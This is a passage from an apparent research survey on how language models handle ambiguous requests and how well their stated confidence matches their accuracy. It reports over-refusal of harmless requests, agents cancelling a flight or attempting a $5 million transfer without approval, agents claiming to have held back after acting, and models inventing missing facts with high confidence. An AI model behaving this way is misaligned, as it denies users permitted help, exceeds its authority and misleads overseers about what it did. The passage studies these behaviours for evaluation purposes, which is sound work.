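The 2023 list of failures included refusing ambiguous questions, but the ten models Su and Cardie tested almost never did so. Refusals are common in some other tests, and the prompt is often a major reason.

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models on questions with accompanying documents. They took questions that the leading models had answered correctly and introduced flaws such as an ambiguous term, a contradiction or a missing fact. The model was supposed to work around a slight flaw and answer, but to refuse and give the right reason if the flaw was serious. The prompt supplied a code for each reason, including one for ambiguity.

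In the simpler of Muhamed and colleagues' two tests, GPT-4o refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. In Su and Cardie's study, the same model refused 0.2% of the ambiguous questions. The tasks differ in several ways, but one obvious difference is that Muhamed and colleagues' prompt presented refusal as a standard response. A company's chatbot with a similar prompt could refuse questions that the model would answer without it, so testers should use the same prompt as the deployed chatbot.

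GPT-4o's caution had a benefit, since it answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused. Across the models, needless and missed refusals had a correlation of −0.78, so models with fewer of one tended to have more of the other. Muhamed and colleagues also found that models often gave "missing information" as their reason for refusing when the real problem was ambiguity. A chatbot that made this mistake could send its user to look for another document when a short clarification would have been enough.

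*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a broader test, found that models abstained too little. It combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as they stand. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't state the dog's weight. A reply counted as an abstention if it asked for the weight, said "I don't know", or included caveats or only a partial answer. Because this definition covers more than refusals, the benchmark doesn't provide a refusal rate.

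Even by this generous standard, the 20 models often failed to abstain. Their success ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models in the Llama family did no better than smaller ones. When models abstained, they were generally right to, which suggests that needless abstention was a smaller problem on these questions.

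Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason before they answer made them worse at abstaining. Abstention was an average of 24% lower in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were built from. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate on questions that had an answer. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy further but did not improve its abstention, and made abstention worse on one dataset.

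The reasoning models often invented the missing information. They sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in the final answer. In the dog example, a model that made up a weight could give the owner an exact but dangerous dose. These comparisons cover only two pairs of models from 2025, and tests that varied how much OpenAI's o1 reasoned had mixed results, so newer reasoning models need their own tests.

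Questions can also be morally ambiguous. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 680 moral dilemmas in which neither choice was clearly better, such as whether to tell a white lie. When asked directly, some commercial models refused to choose in a small number of cases, replying in effect that a language model can't make moral decisions. They chose once the researchers told them not to begin their answers that way.

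The dilemmas were morally ambiguous but clearly worded, and a clarifying question would rarely have helped. The study is therefore evidence that models of that period avoided certain subjects, not that they refused questions with several readings. Scherrer and colleagues also suppressed refusals before collecting their main results, so those results don't show how often users would have encountered a refusal.

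### Requests that only sound dangerous

Models also refuse harmless requests whose wording resembles that of dangerous ones. For example, a model may react to the words "kill" and "child" and refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a child process, even though the question's only plausible meaning is how to stop a piece of software.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which shares its name with Muhamed and colleagues' benchmark, reviews earlier tests of whether models refuse safe prompts. XSTest used 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models refuse few of the prompts in these older tests, but that the harder part of OR-Bench still causes refusals. Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of the prompts in that part. A separate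 filter run by the provider blocked 17.4%, and the model refused 6.2%. About three quarters of the refusals therefore came from the filter, and retraining the model would not have removed them.

Counting refusals by their opening words overcounts them for some models and undercounts them for others. In the same work, a program that looked for standard refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while a judge that considered the whole reply put it at 20.9%. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, which refused more conversationally, the program found 7.0% and the judge 11.5%.

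Refusal rates also depend heavily on the subject. Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence gave 19 models 141 requests about protein design. Each set of three requests posed the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and one subject to the strictest controls. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

Some of these refusals may have been justified, so the overall refusal rate is a poor measure of a model's judgement. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh by refusal rate but was best at refusing the riskiest requests while answering the harmless ones. All the requests stated clearly what the user wanted, so a model that refuses many of them may still handle ambiguous questions well.

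### Whether refusal or guessing is more common

When the meaning of a question is unclear, guessing without saying so is now a more common fault than refusing to answer. In Su and Cardie's study, models answered 96% of ambiguous questions and refused fewer than 2%. In Sadi and colleagues' study, models guessed about twice as often as they refused, even if every abstention is counted as a refusal.

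Refusals were more common than clarifying questions in the sample of ordinary chats. The three models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* refused 2.3% to 4.3% of prompts and asked for clarification on 1.1% to 1.6%. But the sample may have included some harmful requests, which a model is right to refuse, and the report doesn't connect the refusals with ambiguity.

A direct answer is sometimes the best response, so guessing is a fault only when the model doesn't let the user know. Just 5.7% of answers stated an assumption or mentioned the gap, which suggests that models usually guess without saying so. The evidence is weakest for the newest commercial models, because the commercial models Su and Cardie tested are out of date and Sadi and colleagues tested only open-weight models.

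### Users do most of the clarifying

Test questions are usually short and factual, but people also use chatbots for open-ended tasks such as writing a CV. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied real conversations from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label what each turn did, and compared a small sample of its labels with their own.

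Users clarified something in 6% of their turns, and the models did so in 2% of theirs. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, as in "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python," and restated an earlier request in another 5%. WildChat users with several conversations began about one session in ten by correcting or restating a request from the previous half hour.

Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn was a correction or restatement was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% right after another correction or restatement. This doesn't prove that the first misunderstanding caused the second, since a difficult task could cause both.

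The threefold difference in how often people and models ask for clarification comes from comparing people who want help with models that provide it. Shaikh and colleagues also studied conversations in which a person played the assistant, and these human assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the models. Their users needed repairs in only 3% of turns, far less often than the models' users did. This may be because the human assistants' tasks were more routine, and the researchers caution that the tasks differed enough to make direct comparison difficult.

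Models and human assistants differed more in how much they said. Models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that, instead of asking, models cover several things the user might want. A long answer can therefore be another sign that the model has not resolved the ambiguity.

The RIFTS benchmark uses 1,740 opening messages from WildChat, divided into four groups. In three of the groups, the user's next message had usually continued the task, corrected the model or cleared something up. For these messages, a model passes if it asks a suitable question first, which the tested models did only 2.22% of the time. In the fourth group no question was necessary, and the models correctly asked none 96% of the time.

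The 2.22% probably overstates the problem, because RIFTS classifies messages by what users did next rather than by what would have helped them most. "I need to remove a heart" clearly calls for a question, since it could come from a surgeon, a cook or someone editing a picture. But RIFTS also counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a prompt that needs clarification, although a short answer with the common causes would help many users.

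The paper also repeats the 2023 claim that models refuse to handle ambiguity, with the same three citations. Its own findings suggest the opposite, since the models usually answered and left the user to correct any mistakes.

### When the model can act

A wrong guess can do more harm when the model can send emails, cancel bookings or move money. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent had everything it needed and should act. The other task differed in a single detail, such as an ambiguous instruction, missing information or conflicting records, which meant the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

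An agent scores a point only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. By contrast, a model can do well on tests that contain only ambiguous questions by asking about everything.

The best agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, handled just under 60% of pairs correctly. On pairs with an ambiguous action, the 17 models averaged 39%, and the best, GLM-5, reached 53%. Most of these failures came from acting too readily. The models' success rate on these pairs was 37 percentage points higher when they should have acted than when they should have held back.

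Liu and colleagues sorted the attempts at tasks that called for restraint into four outcomes:

- In 59.9%, the agent held back and told the user why, or asked for clarification.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead and gave no warning.
- In 17.8%, it took no harmful action but didn't explain that it had stopped.
- In 2.6%, it carried out the action and also claimed to have held back.

In one case, seven of the models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. A tester who reads only the final message would miss this, because the message sounds cautious. A tester who looks only at the record of actions would count a model as successful even if it stopped without telling the user that the task was unfinished. Liu and colleagues therefore checked both the messages and the actions.

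The agents showed little sign of taking possible harm into account, whereas people ask more often when a mistake would be serious. The agents refused or asked in 63% of the tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, and in 62% of those that only required a report. In one simulation, three models tried to transfer $5 million without approval, and the transfer failed only because the account held too little money.

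## How to measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A wrong guess does less harm if the user knows how far to trust it. The simplest way to test whether a model can provide that information is to ask for its stated confidence, the probability it gives that its answer is right. Calibration is measurable only over many answers, so a tester has to collect them systematically. Hedges such as "probably" need a different test because someone must first decide what probability they express.

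### Collecting and grouping the answers

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose questions that have a definite right answer and resemble the ones the model will face. Include easy and hard ones.
2. Ask for an answer and a probability in the same reply, and explain what the numbers mean.
3. Mark each answer right or wrong without looking at the confidence.
4. Group the answers by confidence, for example in steps of ten percentage points.
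5. Compare the mean confidence in each group with the share of its answers that are right.

For the second step, a tester can use the prompt from *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) to ask the model for its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip, and 25 as a random guess among four options.

The tester also needs a rule for replies without a usable answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each one as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving them out would make a model that refuses hard questions look better than it is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) left them out and kept only the questions that every model had answered, which cut the law-school logic puzzles from 230 to 86. If the discarded puzzles were harder,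 results on the remaining 86 probably understate how overconfident the models were.

Suppose the quiz-writer puts 20 basketball questions to a chatbot and gets these invented results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% | +10 points |
| 70% | 5 | 2 | 40% | +30 points |
| 30% | 5 | 2 | 40% | −10 points |

The chatbot is right 12 times out of 20, or 60%, but its mean confidence is 70%, so it is overconfident by 10 percentage points overall. It is underconfident in the lowest group.

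Groups of five answers are far too small to test calibration. If a perfectly calibrated model gives five answers at 60% confidence, it will get exactly three right only about 35% of the time, so most such groups show a gap by chance. Even with 100 answers and 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about eight points either way.

### Three ways to score the results

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

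ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|,

where the sum runs over the groups b, n_b is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. For the chatbot this is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.15. Zero is perfect. The result depends on the grouping. If the quiz-writer put all 20 answers into one group, the underconfident answers would cancel some of the overconfident ones and ECE would fall to 0.10. ECE also ignores the direction of each gap, so a tester should report the plain difference between mean confidence and accuracy beside it.

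The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the confidence p in each answer and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)².

A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.81. The three groups add 1.70, 1.65 and 1.25, so the chatbot's score is 4.60 ÷ 20, or 0.23. Lower scores are better. Because of the squaring, a model minimizes its expected penalty by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

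AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. The tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and calculates

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has more confidence + half the ties) ÷ all pairs.

Pairing each of the chatbot's 12 right answers with each of its 8 wrong ones makes 96 pairs. The chatbot stated higher confidence in the right answer in 54 pairs and equal confidence in both answers in 28. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (54 + 14) ÷ 96, or 0.71. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

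### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose a second chatbot gives the same 20 answers but states 60% confidence in each. It is right on 60% of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. Yet its confidence can't help the quiz-writer decide which answers to look up, because every answer has the same stated confidence. The table compares it with the original chatbot and with a corrected version of the original, in which the quiz-writer replaces each stated number with the accuracy of its group (80%, 40% and 40%).

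| Version | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Always states 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Corrected | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

A tester who used only ECE would rate the useless constant above the original chatbot's confidence numbers. AUROC doesn't measure overconfidence because it depends only on the order of the numbers, so halving them all would leave it at 0.71. The Brier score depends on both their size and their order, but it also improves when a model answers more questions correctly, so it can't show on its own what went wrong.

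The choice between ECE and AUROC depends on the use. Someone deciding whether an answer is safe enough to print needs stated probabilities that match actual accuracy, and so a low ECE. Someone with time to check only five of 20 answers needs a high AUROC, so that the five with the lowest confidence are the ones most likely to be wrong. Overconfidence is usually easier to fix than poor ranking, because a tester can relabel the confidence numbers, as in the last row. The corrected ECE in that row is zero only because the quiz-writer used the same answers to make the correction and to test it. A fair test would need new questions.

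### Calibration before and after chat training

Early studies examined the probabilities a model assigns internally to its answer options. When Nori and colleagues tested models on medical questions in 2023, GPT-4's probabilities for its most confident answers exceeded their accuracy by only three percentage points, compared with 41 for GPT-3.5.

According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training on text but lost much of that calibration in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the comparison on six open-weight models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects, and took each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the four answer letters.

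| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated, with ECE rising by 0.158 on average. To find out how much of the rise came from the chat format, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the trained models on plain text, without the markers that separate user and assistant turns. The training accounted for 0.131 of the rise and the chat format for 0.027.

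### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

The chat format has a larger effect when someone asks the model to state its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models stated higher confidence in the same answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage and 27 when they used a scale from "very low" to "very high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 11 and 22 points.

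Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. Flattery of the user doesn't explain the effect, because it would push confidence the other way. In the main experiment, though, the model often had no such reason, because the researchers presented each of the four options as its answer, including three wrong ones that it might never have chosen. In tests on open-ended questions, which are closer to ordinary use, the average difference was 17 points when confidence was stated as a percentage.

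A tester can paste the model's answer into a new user message and ask how likely it is to be right, instead of asking "How sure are you?" in the same conversation. In the models tested, this lowered stated confidence and brought it closer to accuracy. If a model is already underconfident, lowering its confidence would move it further from accuracy, so a tester should try both versions on the same answers.

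### Four-option questions on which models should be unsure

Confidence Bench, the source of the prompt above, has 200 questions that ffrench-Constant wrote by hand and keeps private so that no model can have seen them in training. A quarter are spatial puzzles about objects, a quarter are exact calculations, and a quarter ask for a word from a known book, such as the fifth word of a given *Harry Potter* chapter. The rest are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Fifteen models answered every question three times. One volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, answered them once. The table gives some of the results.

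| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.188 |
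| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Picking an option at random and stating 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that, although all five were right more than half the time, because their stated confidence was far enough off to outweigh the benefit of their higher accuracy.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so overconfidence is common but not universal. On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, the figure the prompt specified for a random guess, but they were right far more than 25% of the time. That shouldn't happen if nobody could know the answers. The options probably contained clues, in which case part of the underconfidence comes from the way ffrench-Constant wrote the questions.

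ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that newer models aren't always better calibrated. The evidence for this is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst score of all despite being one of Google's most recent models in the test. It is also a small, cheap model. Among models of the same rank, the newer one did better each time: the Brier score fell from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 across three versions of Claude Opus, and from 0.213 to 0.103 between two versions of Gemini Pro. A buyer should therefore be wary of assuming that a small new model inherits the calibration of its larger sibling.

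The Brier score ranking reflects both calibration and knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score because it was right more often, although its ECE was worse than GPT-5's. The volunteer had the best ECE, but one person is too few to represent human performance.

### An agent that is almost always 98% sure

Multiple-choice questions require little of a model beyond choosing an answer. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models as agents that had to find their answers in a folder of invented financial documents. Each model answered 41 questions three times with only the relevant documents in the folder, and three times with those documents mixed in with others. The models gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer.

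In the easier condition, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its mean confidence was 98.5%, and 82.9% of the answers were right. When the documents were buried, it stated at least 90% confidence in 118 answers, with a mean of 98.4%, and 81.4% of them were right. Its confidence was nearly constant, like that of the chatbot that always states 60%, but it was also about 16 points too high.

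Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. In the easier condition, it was right 95% of the time when it stated at least 90% confidence, and 65% of the time when it stated 80% to 89%. Expected calibration error (ECE), calculated from Sánchez's groups, was about 0.05 for Fable 5 and 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the documents buried, it rose to 0.10 for Fable 5 and 0.19 for Sol. The developers of both models have since released newer ones.

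The grader was too strict, which exaggerates the overconfidence. It marked some correct answers wrong because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". In the easier condition, the grader marked 21 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers wrong. If seven of those were correct, the model's accuracy would be 89%, and the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy would shrink from about 16 points to 10.

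Correcting the marking also lowers the measured share of errors that were confident. Under the original marking, 72% of the six models' wrong answers to the buried questions had a stated confidence of at least 80. Under a provisional re-marking, about half did. Sánchez concludes that many confident errors remain under every marking he tried, but that anyone quoting the exact share should say which marking produced it. The same caution applies to any calibration test, because a right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence.

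### Forecasts about unsolved mathematics

A model can also state how likely it is to succeed at a task it hasn't started. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved spaces using calculus. They told it to choose problems it had at least a 50% chance of settling and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers removed 13 entries, mostly because someone had already solved the problem or its statement was faulty.

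The model settled nine of the other 87 with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, a success rate of 0.103. Its mean stated probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 successes.

| Stated probability | Problems | Mean probability | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 37.5% |
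| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. This is almost exactly the difference between mean stated confidence (0.617) and accuracy (0.103), because the model was overconfident in every group and no gaps cancelled out. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by stating 50% confidence for every problem.

But the stated probabilities still helped to rank the problems. AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance (24%), and five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with time for only a few of these problems would have done well to start with the ones the model rated highest, but would have been misled by taking the percentages literally.

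The model kept only problems it considered promising, which inflates the gap. This kind of selection favors problems whose prospects the model overrated, so some overconfidence was likely even if its estimates for problems in general were sound. The list included no problems the model considered hopeless, so the experiment can't show how it would rate them. The AUROC is also uncertain because it rests on nine successes, several of which were linked problems solved by the same argument.

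### Why the results vary

Question difficulty explains much of the variation in calibration. After publishing their analysis plan, Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles and on spotting false answers, and mostly underconfident on easier science questions and reading comprehension. Psychologists have known about this "hard-easy effect" in people since the 1970s.

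To separate difficulty from subject matter, Michael and colleagues devised a task in which only the difficulty changes. They give a model a person's sex and current age, then ask it to guess the age at which the person will die and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age at death. They calculate the true probability from official life tables. With a one-year margin, the models stated 34% on average when the true figure was 10%. With a 20-year margin, they stated 80% when it was 92%. Widening the margin therefore raised the true probability by 82 percentage points but the stated probability by only 46. When confidence changes less than accuracy, a model will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even if it has no general bias towards overconfidence.

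If a model's confidence doesn't change with difficulty at all, its overconfidence grows by one point for every point of added difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, came close to this, with an increase of almost one point. For DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, the increase was only 0.05 points. The five reasoning models had a mean ECE of 0.04 on this task, compared with 0.15 for the six others. Reasoning doesn't guarantee good calibration, however. GPT-5.6 Sol is a reasoning model, but its confidence was nearly constant at 98%.

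Questions can also be hard because information is missing. If a tester deletes the correct option from a multiple-choice question, every remaining answer is wrong and the model should say so. On medical exam questions altered this way, some models declined to choose an option, while others still chose one with high confidence. Adding signs of clinical doubt to the questions lowered accuracy, but the models' confidence didn't fall to match. This is dangerous in a clinic, where doctors often have to decide before all the test results are in.

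Measured calibration depends as much on how confidence is elicited as on the questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an ECE of 0.17 from the probabilities of the answer letters, 0.44 from the verbal scale and 0.51 from stated percentages. However, Michael and colleagues, whose comparison included the same Llama model, found that stated confidence was, if anything, slightly better calibrated than such internal probabilities.

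The two results probably differ because the studies used different prompts. Michael and colleagues asked for the probabilities of all the options together and scaled them to add up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about one option at a time, and the four percentages for a single question added up to far more than 100%. Testers using multiple-choice questions should therefore ask for all the probabilities at once. An open conversation has no list of options whose probabilities can be made to add up to 100%.

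### Guessing as a measure of behaviour

A tester can also ignore what a model states about its confidence and watch whether it answers when it doesn't know. The company Artificial Analysis does this with *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software. The current version has 3,000 open questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its "hallucination rate" is

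wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model either gets wrong or declines. It excludes right answers, so it differs from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 24 wrong and declines 16. Its hallucination rate is 24 ÷ 40, or 60%, although only 24 of its 84 answers, or 29%, are wrong.

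In autumn 2026, the leading models differed widely in how often they guessed. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported guessing rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at their highest reasoning effort.

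GPT-6.2 Astra guesses often, even though only Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of the test's questions correctly. A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model is accurate. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on an earlier version of the leaderboard, 1%, probably because it declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. A tester should read the rate together with accuracy.

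A single score that combines accuracy and hallucination rate can hide guessing. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index from −100 to 100 that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does neither when a model declines to answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led the first results with 13 points, mainly because of its high accuracy, even though its hallucination rate remained high.

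The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration either. A model that answers 100 questions, states 60% confidence each time and gets 60 right is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declines. Another model might decline 50 questions and answer the other 50 at 99% confidence, getting 40 right. Its hallucination rate is 17%, but it is overconfident by 19 percentage points on the questions it answers.

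A tester can combine the two approaches by asking the model, even when it declines, for the answer it would have given and the probability that this answer is right. If a wrong answer harms the user as much as a right one helps, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50% and otherwise decline. A model that declines at 80% confidence and answers at 30% is misusing its confidence, which neither ECE nor the hallucination rate would show.

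## How to judge confidence expressed in words

Most users never ask a chatbot for a probability, so they judge how sure it is from its wording. "The record is definitely 184", "The record is 184" and "I think the record is 184" all give the quiz-writer the same wrong figure, but with different levels of confidence. A tester therefore has to sort answers by how confident their wording is before comparing confidence with accuracy.

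### Coding the wording

Mielke and colleagues asked annotators to sort BlenderBot's trivia answers into three levels of confidence: admitting ignorance, expressing doubt and answering confidently. Annotators marked correctness separately, so a doubtful answer could be right and a confident one wrong.

Mielke and colleagues found confidence much harder to judge than correctness. All three annotators chose the same level of confidence for only 43.6% of the answers, but they agreed on whether the answer was right for 94.4%. Many replies had the form "I don't know, but I know that...", which both admits ignorance and offers information. BlenderBot had to produce at least 20 tokens, which ruled out a bare "I don't know" and made such replies more likely. The researchers therefore merged the two lower levels of confidence for their main comparison and asked only whether an answer was confident.

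Annotators can also agree on the wrong label. When asked what tool is used to sharpen knives, BlenderBot replied "It is called a whetstone", and all three annotators coded the reply as doubtful, although nothing in it expresses doubt. They may have coded their own doubts about the answer, since the answer key had "steel". A tester can reduce this risk by having one group code the wording without seeing the answer key and another group mark correctness.

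A list of hedges such as "I think" and "might" misses other ways of expressing doubt. In their 2023 study, Zhou and colleagues also counted attributing information to a source and acknowledging limitations. "According to a fan site, it's 184" contains no hedge, but the attribution gives the quiz-writer reason to doubt the figure.

Recent studies replace the levels with a score from 0 to 1 for how decisive an answer sounds. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define decisiveness as the probability a reader would give that the statement is true, judging only by the reply. They had a language model assign the scores, which generally agreed with people's ratings of the same phrases in their own check on 100 answers.

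Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result in *MetaFaith*, where they added hedges to 300 answers and compared automated scores with survey ratings of those hedges. The 2024 scoring method had a correlation of only 0.21 with the ratings, while their revised method reached 0.67. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, report 0.88 for short answers with a newer judge model. Anyone using a model to score wording should therefore have people rate a sample of the same replies, especially when comparing results from different years.

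### Comparing the wording with correctness

Once the answers have labels, the tester can calculate what share of the answers at each level of confidence are right. If the wording is informative, confident answers will be right more often than doubtful ones. The table shows three invented chatbots that each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

| Chatbot | Hedged answers | Share of those right | Unhedged answers | Share of those right |
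|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 0 | – | 100 | 60% |
| Hedges everything | 100 | 60% | 0 | – |
| Hedges selectively | 40 | 25% | 60 | 83% |

Hedging every answer, like stating 60% confidence every time, doesn't tell users which answers to check. Only the third chatbot's hedges do that. Sadi and colleagues found that three quarters of wrong answers were unhedged, but judging the wording also requires the share of right answers that were unhedged. If that share is also three quarters, the wording doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

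Mielke and colleagues trained BlenderBot to express doubt more selectively. They built a program, the calibrator, to estimate the chance that an answer was right. They then trained the chatbot to reword an answer with more or less confidence without changing its content. If the calibrator's estimate was above 37.5%, the chatbot worded the answer confidently, and otherwise it expressed doubt. When asked what kind of animal a frogmouth is, the original chatbot stated that frogmouths are a type of amphisbaenian, a legless reptile. The retrained one replied, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish." A frogmouth is a bird, so the second answer is still wrong but less misleading.

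| | Original chatbot | Retrained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers, out of 3,793 | 1,062 | 72 |
| Confident answers that were right | About 145 | 28 |
| Share of confident answers that were right | 13.7% | 38.9% |

The share of confident answers that were right nearly tripled, from 13.7% to 38.9%, because the retrained chatbot made far fewer confident statements. It spoke confidently in under 2% of its answers, and most of the answers that the original had given confidently and correctly were now hedged or different. Mielke and colleagues also tested a version told to express doubt every time. It still sounded confident in 0.7% of its answers, and 22.2% of those were right. The calibrator's version did better, so its confidence was of some use in predicting whether an answer was right.

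BlenderBot got only about 5% of all the questions right, so expressing doubt about almost everything was reasonable.

Later chatbots were far more knowledgeable but still too confident. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that publicly available models tended not to express uncertainty, even when their answers were wrong. When prompted, the models could express their confidence, but on average 47% of their confident answers were wrong. That figure depends partly on how hard the questions were, and the models are now old, so it isn't an estimate for current chatbots.

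### Whether the words match the model's own uncertainty

A model can sound surer than its accuracy warrants because its wording doesn't reflect its uncertainty, or because it consistently favours a wrong answer. To detect the first problem, Yona and colleagues compare a response's wording with the model's own uncertainty instead of with the truth. They call the response faithful if its wording matches that uncertainty.

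Like Cole and colleagues, they estimate the model's confidence from repeated answers, in this case the share of 20 that don't contradict the original. They then calculate

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|,

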